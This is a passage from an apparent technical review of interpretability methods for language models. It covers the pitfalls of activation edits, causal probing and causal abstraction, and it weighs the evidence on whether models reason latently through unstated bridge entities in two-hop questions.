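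On the pronoun task in Liu and Chen's experiments, distrusting edited representations that lay far from ordinary ones would have worked worse than guessing. Edits that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to ordinary representations than edits that succeeded through the model's own mechanism. Two common distance measures scored 0.21 to 0.46 at identifying the planted-pathway edits, where guessing scores 0.5. One likely reason is that a planted pathway can change the answer after a small edit, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

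Looking at what happened after the edit worked better. Liu and Chen reran each edited model while keeping the units in later feed-forward blocks within the ranges they have in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the answer's lead disappeared. This measure scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway showed up in individual units.

Researchers can also try to prevent the problem. Grant and colleagues trained interventions to stay closer to ordinary representations. Liu and Chen used DAS on GPT-2 with an added penalty for unusual activity in later layers. On the pronoun task, the penalty cut the share of successes that ran through visible planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they kept DAS away from the model's genuine signal, it found false successes despite the penalty.

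### Making a word more likely

Steering can also produce the right answer by directly raising that answer's score. Suppose the direction for Italy contains a little of the direction for Rome, so that adding the Italy direction at strength 10 raises Rome's score by 3. If Paris was ahead by 2, the model now answers Rome, though it may never have looked up Italy's capital. This is a particular concern with the J-lens, because its directions are defined by the words they make more likely.

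*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests whether swapping an intermediate concept works because that concept's vector already contains some of the answer's vector. In the question about the animal that spins webs, for example, the vector for "spider" might contain some of the vector for "8". If that were why the swap worked, swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer directly should take effect at the same depth. In successful trials, the swap of the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier, which is good evidence that the model still had further computation to do after the swap.

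Another test is to make the same edit while asking different questions. A direction that only makes the model more likely to say "Beijing" should not change its answer to a question about a continent. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the representation of France with that of China in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. They call this a test of broadcast, meaning that many different processes can use the same representation.

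### When an edit fails

The full broadcast test covered countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four questions with twelve swaps each, for a total of 192 trials. The answer that fitted the swapped-in item ranked first in 76 of them. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101.

The successes support claim 3 for the items and questions where they occurred. But the 116 failures at normal strength don't show that the model wasn't using the concept. Failures were most common where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens directions, so there was little to swap. The improvement at double strength suggests that some of the original edits were too weak, although a stronger edit is also more likely to push the model outside its normal range.

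Number words had the weakest presence, and swapping them worked poorly. Gurnee and colleagues give two possible explanations. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the representations that the lens finds, or it may represent them in directions that don't line up with the vectors for number words. The edits may also have come too late. These prompts named the item ("the capital of France is"), so layers before the edited ones may already have looked up part of the answer.

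A researcher could separate these explanations by finding the number directions with another method, such as a probe trained on many uses of each number, and repeating the swaps along those directions. If the swaps then worked, the original failure would be evidence of a limitation in the lens and would show very little about how the model handles numbers.

An ablation can also seem to have little effect because other components compensate for it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer during factual recall, another attention layer increased its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for individual attention heads on ordinary text. It occurred in many later layers of several models but was imperfect and noisy.

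A model may seem to compensate for an ablated component only because a later component no longer counteracts it. Suppose one component adds 5 to the lead of Paris, and a later one subtracts 60% of whatever the first adds. The lead is then 5 − 3 = 2. If a researcher ablates the first component, the second has nothing to subtract, so the lead falls by 2 instead of 5. The difference of 3 comes from the lost subtraction, though it looks as if another component has supplied it.

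*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that such counterweights are already active in the intact model. On the task with Mary and John, seven later heads fitted the paper's account of how compensation varies with ablation strength, and all seven were counterweights. The distinction matters for claim 4 because only a real backup is a second route to the answer. In both cases, though, a small drop in performance greatly understates what the ablated component was doing.

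### Changing one property and nothing else

Many of these problems would be smaller if researchers could change exactly one piece of information. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how close existing methods come. They trained separate probes, which played no part in making the edits, and used them to compare representations before and after:

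completeness = 1 − distance(probe's output for the edited property, intended output)

selectivity = 1 − distance(probe's output for another property after the edit, output before) / largest possible distance

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but incomplete. An edit that wrecks the whole representation may be complete but won't be selective.

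The experiments used BERT and sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", with the verb hidden. The property to change was whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural. The property to leave alone was the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys" in a phrase such as "with the keys"). These are the results for three of the methods at BERT's last layer, each at its most reliable strength:

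| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves the representation to the other side of linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Changes the representation to make a non-linear probe report the other value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes the directions that linear probes use | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

With every method, stronger edits changed the subject's number more completely but eventually disturbed the other noun too. More complete edits also affected BERT's choice of verb more, so a study that uses a weak method can easily underestimate how much a model relies on a property.

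INLP and AlterRep used the same probes, so the large gap between their scores comes from INLP erasing the property while AlterRep replaces it. Canby and colleagues suggest this matters because replacing singular with plural gives a representation that could belong to a real sentence ("the boys"), whereas no English sentence has a subject without number. The separate probes never saw such a representation in training, so INLP's low score may partly reflect their errors on unfamiliar representations, and not just information that INLP failed to erase.

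It is less clear which kind of method is best. In the 2024 version of the study, non-linear edits were more reliable in most layers, but AlterRep, a linear method, was more reliable in the last three. In the published version, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025) report that non-linear edits are almost always more reliable. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) introduced a method that reached perfect completeness on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, and was more reliable than AlterRep and FGSM on all but one set of tests. But all these scores depend on probes, and a probe can easily miss a change that would affect the model.

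### Matching a network to an algorithm

A more demanding approach is to write down the whole proposed strategy as an algorithm and check that edits to the network have the same results as edits to the algorithm. If they do, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This requires mapping each variable in the algorithm to a part of the network's state.

Suppose a model adds three numbers, and a researcher proposes that it computes (a + b) + c:

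s = a + b

answer = s + c

Suppose an algorithm adds three numbers by first computing s, the sum of the first two. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, s is 3 and the answer is 6. For 10, 20 and 30, s is 30 and the answer is 60. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the algorithm on the first set but takes s from the second, which gives 30 + 3 = 33. They then run the network on the first set, replacing the part that supposedly holds s with its value from a run on the second set. If the network also answers 33, the trial counts as a match. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of matches over many pairs of inputs.

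The test is informative because different contents lead to different answers:

| What the replaced part holds | Network's answer |
|---|---|
| a + b | 30 + 3 = 33 |
| b + c | 1 + 50 = 51 |
| a alone | 10 + 2 + 3 = 15 |
| The final answer | 60 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |

An edit that only disrupted the network, or only made the second run's answer more likely, would be very unlikely to produce 33 repeatedly.

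Yet a network can pass this test without computing a + b as a separate step. Suppose a layer holds a, b and c as three separate numbers, and the next layer adds all three at once. The researcher patches along the diagonal between a and b, which changes their sum but not their difference. The pair (1, 2) becomes (14.5, 15.5), and the network answers 14.5 + 15.5 + 3 = 33. The same network would also pass a test for a + (b + c). A perfect score therefore shows that the network behaves under these edits as if it used the algorithm, which is weaker than claim 4. Addition makes this unusually easy, and no single direction would work for (a × b) + c.

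### When the map does the work

In the example above, the map was a single direction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed the map to be arbitrarily complicated. They proved that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, in the sense that interchange interventions test.

In the three-number example, suppose a layer's vector differs for every input. A sufficiently complex map can then recover a, b and c from the vector, add a and b itself, and label the sum s. When the researcher replaces s = 3 with s = 30, the map must convert the new labels back into a vector for the network. Any vector that makes the network answer 33 will do. This works whether the network itself adds a and b first, b and c first, or all three at once.

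The two main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input and that, for each answer, every layer has some possible state that leads to it. The others are that the inputs can be listed, that the network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order, and that the network solves the task. Sutter and colleagues admit that the two main assumptions can fail in real networks, though they think both hold well enough in practice.

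Their experiments went further than the theorem, because the maps also worked on networks that could not do the task. The experiments used Pythia models and sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear and then uses it to choose a name. With a non-linear map, the interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even on models with random weights. The researchers also matched the algorithm, though less accurately, to the trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which had never learned the task. Even a perfect match can't show how a network does the task if the network can't do it.

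When researchers train the map that determines what an intervention changes, the map can learn the task itself. Probes were already known to have this problem, but interventions seemed to avoid it because they test what the network does with the information.

The usual reply is to restrict the map, most often to linear maps such as the rotations used in DAS. This restores much of the test's value. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the most complex maps gave nearly perfect matches both before training and at every stage of it. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress on the task. But they were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so linear maps may also learn some of the task.

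Restricting the search to linear maps assumes that the model stores the relevant variables linearly. If it doesn't, the search can miss a variable that the model uses. Sutter and colleagues see no general solution, and recommend linear maps only where there is reason to think the assumption holds. The success of linear maps can't justify the assumption, because the assumption is supposed to make that success meaningful.

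Testing on new inputs offers some protection even when the map isn't linear. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their non-linear map no longer worked well. For the sum, a researcher could fit the map on some numbers and test it on others. But the new inputs have to differ in the right way, because the same kind of map did generalise to new sentences when the names were familiar. An interchange score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which maps the researchers allowed and how the test inputs differed from the training inputs.

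## Do models reason through intermediate facts they never state?

Two-hop questions like the one about champagne are the most studied test of the two-step route. The bridge entity appears in neither the question nor the answer, so a model that represents it must have inferred it. The two-step route also predicts exactly how the answer should change when someone replaces that entity. But according to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, ordinary text is full of cues that lead straight to an answer, so it is hard to tell a real chain of steps from a reliable shortcut.

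### Two effects in Llama 2

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, made the first large attempt to find two-step reasoning in ordinary pretrained models. They wrote 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types and ran them on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. One prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The answer is Lula, and the unstated intermediate step, called the bridge entity, is Stevie Wonder.

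To test the first hop, they took the hidden representation x at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and applied the logit lens. The entity recall score is the log probability that the lens gives to the first token of the bridge entity's name:

recall(x) = log softmax(W norm(x)) at "Stevie"

They then replaced the song with one by a different singer, such as "Thriller", and checked whether the original prompt scored higher. If the description made no difference, the original prompt would score higher half the time.

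To test the second hop, they compared the model's output probabilities for the two-hop prompt, p₂, with those for the direct prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", p₁. The consistency score is

consistency = −½ H(p₁, p₂) − ½ H(p₂, p₁)

where H is the cross-entropy, which is large when one set of probabilities predicts the other badly. The score doesn't depend on the right answer. A model that wrongly believes the mother's name is Mary can still be consistent by answering Mary both times. Yang and colleagues nudged x in the direction that raises recall fastest,

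x′ = x + α∇recall(x)

and calculated whether consistency starts to rise as α increases from zero. Here too, chance is one half, and a model with random weights scored 50%.

These are the results at the best layer for each test:

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, changing the song | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, changing the relation ("a plagiarist of" for "the singer of") | 63% | 64% | 76% |
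| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Only the first effect grew with model size. The two effects occurred together on roughly 40% of prompts, compared with the 25% expected if each had an independent 50% chance of occurring. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate was 46% when the researchers changed the song and 38% when they changed the relation.

The joint figure adds very little to the two separate ones, although comparing it with the 25% baseline makes it look more informative. If the two effects were independent, with one occurring on 71% of prompts and the other on 64%, both would occur on 0.71 × 0.64 = 45% of prompts, close to the 46% observed. For the changed relation, the product is 40% and the observed figure is 38%. The comparison is rough because the best layers for the two tests can differ, but it gives no sign that prompts with a strong first hop are more likely to have a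 second one.

Even a strong correlation would not show that the model reasons through the intermediate fact. The first test shows that the description makes the model recall Stevie Wonder, and the second shows that slightly stronger recall would affect the output. A model could pass both tests and still get its answer from a direct link between "Superstition" and Lula. To reason through the intermediate fact, the model must use the recall triggered by the description to produce its answer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites later analyses in which models retrieved the bridge entity correctly but their higher layers often didn't use it.

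The second test is also lenient. It counts only whether the nudge made the outputs agree more, so a very slight increase counts as much as a changed answer. And if the direction for "Stevie" overlaps with the one for "Lula", the nudge partly pushes the model toward the answer directly.

Some types of prompt did much better than average. In the 70-billion-parameter model, 12 of the 52 types passed the threshold for strong evidence of both hops when the researchers changed the song or its equivalent. That threshold was a joint figure of 64% (80% of 80%), so the abstract's claim that these prompts use the pathway "in more than 80%" of cases is too strong. Prompts that ask for the national anthem of a country identified by its president passed in all three models, at 66 to 82%.

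Yang and colleagues make modest claims. They looked for one route, one layer at a time, and did not test whether it was the main source of the answer. They think their figures may understate how often models take two steps, since a first hop at one layer could feed a second hop elsewhere. That is quite possible, but the same design could also make the figures too high.

### Replacing the bridge entity

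Swapping the bridge entity comes closer to testing the chain, because a model that reasons in two steps should then give one particular new answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers used the lens-coordinate swap described earlier on 50 two-hop prompts. They replaced each bridge entity with a random one of the same kind, and counted a success only if the answer that fitted the new entity became the model's first choice. This happened in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

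A general disturbance would not produce the right number of legs for an ant, or the capital of whichever country the researchers picked, in most trials. For the prompts where the swap worked, the result is therefore good evidence for claim 3, that the information plays the role of the named variable. It is weaker evidence for claim 4, because the model might normally get the same answer from a direct association.

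The earlier ablation of the strongest lens directions cut accuracy on these prompts almost to zero. If the model relied mainly on a direct association that did not depend on those directions, much of that accuracy should have survived. But the ablation also badly hurt performance on TriviaQA, a benchmark of trivia questions, so it may damage recall of facts in general as well as the step through the bridge.

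### The possibility that France already contains Paris

Nanda's alternative to the two-step route, mentioned at the start, is that a model registers "Frenchness" and separately registers that the answer should be a capital, then adds the two. In its simplest form, the vectors for the words would be

France = FRENCH + country

Paris = FRENCH + capital

with the same pattern for Italy and Rome. Replacing France with Italy then moves the hidden representation by

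(ITALIAN + country) − (FRENCH + country) = ITALIAN − FRENCH

and replacing Paris with Rome moves it by

(ITALIAN + capital) − (FRENCH + capital) = ITALIAN − FRENCH

The two edits are identical. A researcher who swaps the bridge entity would see the answer change from Paris to Rome and conclude that the model had looked up Italy's capital, even though the edit had in effect swapped the answer. This is an extreme case of the vector overlap discussed in the previous section.

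The depth test from that section also counts against the additive account. In Sonnet 4.5, the bridge swap took effect a median of about 17 percent of the model's depth earlier than the answer swap. In some layers, then, replacing the bridge changes the answer while replacing the answer itself does much less, presumably because the answer isn't there yet. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda treats this as the main reason to doubt the additive account. It is a good reason, but the measurement covers only the trials in which the bridge swap succeeded, and a median can hide individual prompts for which the additive account is correct. The account is more plausible for "France" and "Paris", which might share a vector, than for "spider" and "8", where it is hard to see what the shared vector would be.

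Anthropic's researchers also checked whether their results depended on using the lens to represent the bridge entity. For each of 90 two-hop prompts, they built a probe direction for the bridge entity without the lens. They averaged the hidden representations from prompts that hinted at the same entity through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the entities. Because the questions varied, Paris, for example, should contribute much less to the direction for France than if every prompt had asked for the capital.

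They next split each probe direction in two. One part was a combination of 25 lens vectors, which accounted for about 10 to 15% of the direction's variance, and the other was everything else. These are the shares of trials in which each swap produced the answer for the new bridge entity:

| What the researchers swapped | New answer ranked first |
|---|---|
| The lens vectors for the two entities' names | 60% |
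| The part of the probe made of lens vectors | 61% |
| The rest of the probe | 28% |
| The rest of the probe, with the lens part held fixed | 6% |

In the last row, the researchers kept the lens coordinates for the bridge entity at their ordinary values while they swapped the rest of the probe. The fall from 28% to 6% suggests that the rest worked mostly by causing later layers to write the new entity into the lens directions. So a small part of what identifies France to a probe has most of the effect on the answer.

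This makes it less likely that the swap succeeds because of a peculiarity of a single word's lens vector. It does much less to rule out the additive account, because every question about France would share Frenchness, so averaging over questions would preserve it. Holding the lens part fixed also fixes the coordinates of every word in it, which could directly block the new answer if any of those words is close to the answer. The difference in depth remains the better evidence.

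### A replication in which the answer swap won

Nanda and two colleagues repeated the two-hop experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B, using new questions suited to the model's abilities. Swapping the bridge entity had a weak effect, which at first looked like a successful replication. They then found swapping the answer to "strictly dominate" swapping the bridge entity.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's result, because the two-step route doesn't predict that a bridge swap will work better than an answer swap in general. An answer swap writes the new answer straight into the representation, whereas a bridge swap works only if the model then completes another look-up. The two-step route does predict that the bridge swap will work better at some layers after the model has found the bridge and before it has found the answer. Nanda's summary doesn't report how the comparison varied with depth.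 If the answer swap worked better at every layer, the result counts against the two-step route for these questions, but if it worked better only overall, the result is little evidence either way.

Nanda attributes the result to the dataset, because the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included pairs such as France and Paris, for which the additive account is most plausible. On some of the prompts Nanda inspected, the bridge and answer swaps worked about equally well, as that account predicts. The explanation is reasonable, but it implies that for some familiar questions, in at least one capable model, a successful bridge swap may not be evidence of a step from bridge to answer. A claim that models use the two-step route would then need to exclude such questions (claim 5).

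The model could matter too, because Qwen 3.6 27B is weaker than Sonnet 4.5 and may rely more on direct associations. The questions it can answer without writing anything down may mostly be ones for which such associations exist. If so, the effects of the dataset and the model are hard to separate, since the team chose the questions to suit the model.

A better experiment would give both models the same questions, grouped by how closely a single fixed offset turns each bridge entity's vector into the answer's vector, and compare the two swaps at each layer within each group. If the bridge swap had the larger effect at some layer in Qwen on questions with no such offset, the dataset would explain why the two models' results differed. If it never did in Qwen but still did in Sonnet, the models probably use different strategies. Until someone runs this experiment, Nanda's explanation seems the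 most likely, and the two-hop result is better established for Claude than for language models in general.

### Attention heads that find the country

Gemma-2-27B, another model of the same size, does appear to represent the bridge entity separately from the answer. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) studied it on puzzles such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa,". The right continuation is Ottawa, because Oshawa is in Canada and Ottawa is its capital. The prompt names no countries, and the model has to infer the rule from the examples.

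The researchers took the output of a pair of attention heads in layer 24 from a puzzle about telephone codes ("Shenzhen, 86. Nantes, 33. Oshawa,"), whose answer is 1, and patched it into a puzzle about capitals. The patch should have made "1" more likely if the heads carried the answer. If they carried the country, Canada, it should have favoured "Ottawa", which is the answer to neither puzzle.

In one set of trials, the researchers patched from puzzles that paired universities with telephone codes into puzzles that paired cities with capitals. The capital of the university puzzle's country rose into the model's ten most likely answers at least 73% of the time and became the most likely answer more than 40% of the time. Without the patch, it usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands. The patch can't have simply carried over the university puzzle's answer, because that answer was a telephone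 code.

The paper describes the mechanism as step-by-step composition, in which these heads find the country and later heads turn it into a capital. The evidence for the first step is much stronger. The later heads produce similar vectors whenever the expected output is a capital, even in control prompts where the researchers shuffled the answers to preserve only the type of output. They seem to carry the general idea of a capital rather than a particular one. A model would need this information whether it looked up Canada's capital or added "Canada" to "capital". The experiment is therefore good evidence for an unstated intermediate fact, but it doesn't show how the model uses that fact.

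The mechanism also depended on the prompt. The 73% figure comes from puzzles with 20 examples. With two examples, the patch was far weaker, and in 30% of cases the capital it favoured still ranked around 1,000th or lower. Yet the heads' outputs still differed noticeably between countries, so the country was to some extent readable even when the model made little use of it. A smaller version, Gemma-2-2B, had a weak and noisy form of the same mechanism and was much less accurate.

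### A shortcut that works on new questions

*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025) shows that a model can answer a two-step question correctly without taking two steps, even if it never saw the question's subject and answer together in training. For example, a model that has learned that champagne comes from France and that Paris is the capital of France could name the capital of the country champagne comes from without first identifying the country, even if it had never seen champagne and Paris together.

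Researchers trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts of the form "a leads to b" and "b leads to c", then asked for the c that belongs to a. The models learned the individual facts but failed to combine them. Patching suggested that they could not use the result of the first step as the input to the second. When the researchers took the hidden representation in which the model had just worked out b from a, and put it where b would normally appear as an input, the model could not continue to c. Training had not required the model's representation of b as an output to resemble its representation of b as an input.

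The remedy was to add examples in which the model simply repeats b, which Lin and colleagues call an identity bridge. The models could then answer two-hop questions they had never seen. So could a much simpler network with a single layer, which has no room for one look-up to follow another. Each input token gives every possible output a fixed score, and the network adds the scores up. Here is how such a network could handle champagne, with made-up numbers:

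| Input | France | Italy | Paris | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "champagne" | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "country that makes" | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| "capital of" | −4 | −4 | 4 | 4 |

For the country that makes champagne, the network adds the first two rows. France gets 7, Italy 4, Paris 1 and Rome 0, so the answer is France. For the capital of that country, it adds all three rows. France gets 3, Italy 0, Paris 5 and Rome 4, so the answer is Paris. The relations only select the type of output. Paris scores higher than Rome only because of the single point in the "champagne" row, a direct association between "champagne" and "Paris" that the network formed without ever seeing the two words together.

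The association arises because training favors weights with a simple shared structure. To learn the single facts and the repetition, the network must give high scores to both "France" and "Paris" when the input is "France", and to "France" when the input is "champagne". The simplest weights that do this make the "champagne" row resemble the "France" row, which also raises the score for "Paris" somewhat when the input is "champagne". Lin and colleagues prove that this is enough for correct answers in the simplest version of the task, where each starting item leads to only one answer, and that the network fails without the repetition examples.

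This one-layer network works roughly as the additive account describes. A model using the two-step route can answer questions about a new product as soon as it learns where the product comes from. The one-layer network can do something similar with no intermediate step, so success on new combinations can't by itself distinguish the two-step route from the additive one.

The shortcut has a weakness that researchers could look for. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of first relations grew from one to nine, which gave each starting item more possible answers. This happened in the one-layer network, in a standard GPT-2 and in small models built like Llama, Qwen and Gemma. A plausible reason is that a sum of fixed scores can't easily make the right answer depend on a combination of inputs. When the researchers trained GPT-2 with stronger pressure towards simple weights, it kept more of its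 accuracy, and its representation of "a plus the first relation" moved closer to its representation of b, as a real second step would require. The same architecture can therefore end up closer to either strategy, depending on its training.

Lin and colleagues believe that large pretrained models also use the shortcut, but their evidence for this is weaker. They trained such models further on single facts, then gave them prompts that left out the first relation, such as a novel's title followed by "was born in the city of", with no mention of the author. For questions the models could now answer in full, the probability they gave the author's birthplace had risen. This may reflect a direct link from novel to city, but a model that takes two steps could also have inferred that the prompt meant the author, as a human reader probably would. Intervening on the model's representation of the author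 would help to distinguish these explanations.

Small models can also learn to reason through the full chain. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models from scratch on facts about 500 invented people and 20 relations. Unlike Lin and colleagues, they included many combined questions in the training set. With enough of these questions, the models reached 100% accuracy on held-out questions with two, three and four hops. Probes and patching indicated that the four-hop model found the bridge entities one after another, in successively deeper layers.

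The obstacle to learning more hops was the amount of training data required. About 20,000 questions were enough for two hops, but three hops required ten times as many and four hops a hundred times as many. Most of this growth came from the number of possible combinations of relations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, 20,000 questions were enough for four hops. More hops also require more layers, since each look-up needs the result of the one before it.

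The two sets of experiments make it unlikely that a model uses one strategy for every two-hop question it can answer. They don't establish what a commercial model does, because its training text contains some combinations of facts thousands of times and others never.

### Answers that appear before the steps

If a model works through a chain in order, its bridge entities should become readable at earlier layers than its answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion*, using GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four hops. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly and for which it also got each individual fact right. They read the hidden representations with Patchscopes.

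For Llama 3, these are the average earliest layers at which each item became readable. The bridge entity is read at the question's subject (the word "champagne" in the champagne question), and the answer is read at the question's last token.

| Hops | First bridge entity | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared before the final answer, as expected. On four-hop questions, the final answer appeared before the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall a wide range of associated facts, including some from late in the chain, and that attention in deeper layers selects among them. An early trace of the answer would then be a tentative association formed before the model has worked through the chain. Their interventions suggest that these traces influence the answer, more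 so in the weaker model and on questions with more hops.

The reversal, called "layer-order inversion," does not appear in all the results. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity in four-hop questions became readable at layer 5.4 on average and the final answer at layer 9.5, which is the ordinary order, though only 42 questions qualified.

Patchscopes can also make a step seem to happen too early, because the model goes on processing the representation in the new prompt and may work out a later fact there. An answer that is a common word, such as the name of a large country, is more likely to appear by chance in the noisy completions that early layers produce. Liu and colleagues filtered the completions to reduce such accidents and still found the reversal for Llama 3's four-hop questions. But finding a readable answer early still supports only claim 1, and a model could hold an early guess and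 also work through the steps.

These results fit the sequential picture for two-hop questions, but they are a reason not to extend it to longer questions without further tests, especially in models of this size.

### A two-hop question with no shortcut

All the questions about real facts have the same weakness, because the answer may have appeared next to the subject in the model's training text. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this by putting facts with random names and years in the prompt, so no association from training could help. Three sentences give people's birth years, such as "Ann was born in 1987". Three more each link a new person to one of them, such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The model must then complete "Bob was born in the year of".

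Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on one to two trillion tokens of text. When the prompt stated the requested year directly, every model was right at least 99% of the time. On the two-hop version, almost all stayed within five points of the 33.3% expected from guessing among three years. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did clearly better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the sentences. A model that solved a quarter of the questions and guessed the rest would also score 50%, since ¼ + ¾ × ⅓ = ½.

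This experiment tested behaviour, and Allen-Zhu did not look for a representation of Ann inside the models. It also tested combining facts stated in the prompt, which may develop separately from combining facts stored in the weights. The models were only pretrained, and Llama 3.1 8B is the same size but was trained on about 15 times as much text. The result therefore doesn't show that Llama 3 lacks the two-step route, let alone that Claude does.

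Allen-Zhu's test affects how to read two-hop results from small models. If a small model can name the capital of the country that makes champagne but can't link Bob to Ann's birth year, that makes it more likely that the model answered the champagne question by direct association. A version of the test would also usefully complement the swap experiments on larger models. A researcher could replace Ann's vector with another person's inside the model and see whether Bob's birth year changes to match. Because the prompt assigns the years at random, training could not have put Ann's birth year, 1987, in her vector, although the model might still add it while reading the sentence about her.

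## What can be concluded when the model lacks the facts the task needs?

If a lens finds no trace of France, the model may not have learned where champagne comes from, so the missing readout doesn't show that it lacks the two-step strategy. A right answer can also mislead, since a model that has learned nothing about champagne may still answer Paris because "champagne" looks French or because Paris is a common answer to questions about capitals.

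Before interpreting how a model handles a task, researchers usually test separately whether it knows each fact the task needs. Here they would ask, in two separate questions, where champagne comes from and what the capital of France is.

### How missing facts distort an average

Suppose a lens finds the bridge entity on 80% of the questions whose facts a model knows. On the rest it finds the bridge 10% of the time, through guesses or noise. If k is the share of questions whose facts the model knows, the overall rate is

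r = 0.8k + 0.1(1 − k) = 0.1 + 0.7k

A model that has the facts for 60% of the questions scores 52%, and one that has them for 30% scores 31%. A researcher who saw only these scores might conclude that the first model reasons through the bridge much more often, although both models handle the questions whose facts they have in the same way.

Missing facts can also cause models to be ranked wrongly by how often they show the bridge. For example, a third model might have the facts for 90% of the questions and show the bridge on half of those and on 10% of the rest. Its total would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 46%, compared with 31% for the second model, even though the second model shows the bridge far more reliably when it has the facts. Larger models have usually learned more facts, which may partly explain why the first-hop effect grew with model size in the Llama 2 experiments.

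### Right answers that don't come from recall

A model can correctly answer even a question about a single fact in several ways. Asked where Astrid Lindgren was born, it may recall a memorised answer or infer Sweden from her Swedish-sounding name. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* that interpretability methods give different results in these cases.

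Saynova and colleagues re-examined an influential causal tracing experiment. In causal tracing, researchers corrupt the model's representation of the subject, then restore the original hidden state at one token and layer and measure how much of the answer's probability returns. The feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, at the subject's last token, had the largest effect, and the original researchers concluded that models retrieve facts there. The experiment used 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. Saynova and colleagues judged that the model probably relied on superficial cues for 510 of these, and that 365 concerned facts too obscure for it to have memorised.

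They therefore built separate sets of prompts for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. For exact recall, they kept correct answers about well-known subjects that stayed the same across several wordings and had no obvious cue. For heuristics, they invented people, about whom the model can't have memorised anything, and kept the answers it still gave consistently. Guesses were answers of the right type, such as a city, that changed with the wording. A fourth set contained ordinary text with no fact to complete. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

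| Type of prompt | Where restoring the hidden state mattered most | Fall in the answer's probability after blocking attention to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Middle feed-forward blocks, subject's last token | 80% |
| Heuristics | No single position | About none |
| Guesses | Late layers, prompt's last token | 40% |
| Ordinary text | Late layers, prompt's last token | 7% |

Of the three kinds of factual prompt, only exact recall clearly reproduced the pattern from the earlier experiment. But when the researchers pooled all three in roughly equal numbers, the average also showed the pattern, even though 67% of the prompts came from sets that didn't. One possible reason is that models are more confident when they recall a fact exactly. The researchers say such a mixture would have produced the earlier result, but they don't claim that it did.

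The heuristics set consists of invented people and the exact-recall set consists of famous ones, so the comparison confounds how the model answers with how familiar the names are. Saynova and colleagues also found questionable prompts that their filters had missed. Still, the results are a strong reason not to treat all right answers as coming from the same process.

### Two-hop questions with known facts and no shortcuts

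A model may also answer a two-hop question through a direct association between subject and answer. One such question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Her name and "United States" often occur together in text, so a model could answer correctly without working out the year, 1984.

SOCRATES, a 2025 set of 7,232 two-hop questions, combines a knowledge check with a search for such shortcuts. It excludes questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training text. The evaluation also removes cases that a model could answer by guessing or from part of the question, then measures how often the model answers the two-hop question when it knows both single facts.

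The best models succeeded on more than 80% of these questions when the bridge entity was a country, but on only about 6% when it was a year. Missing facts can't explain the gap, because the models had passed the knowledge check in both cases. An average over all the questions would have described neither kind well. Good evidence that a model uses the two-step route for countries therefore doesn't show that it uses the same route for years.

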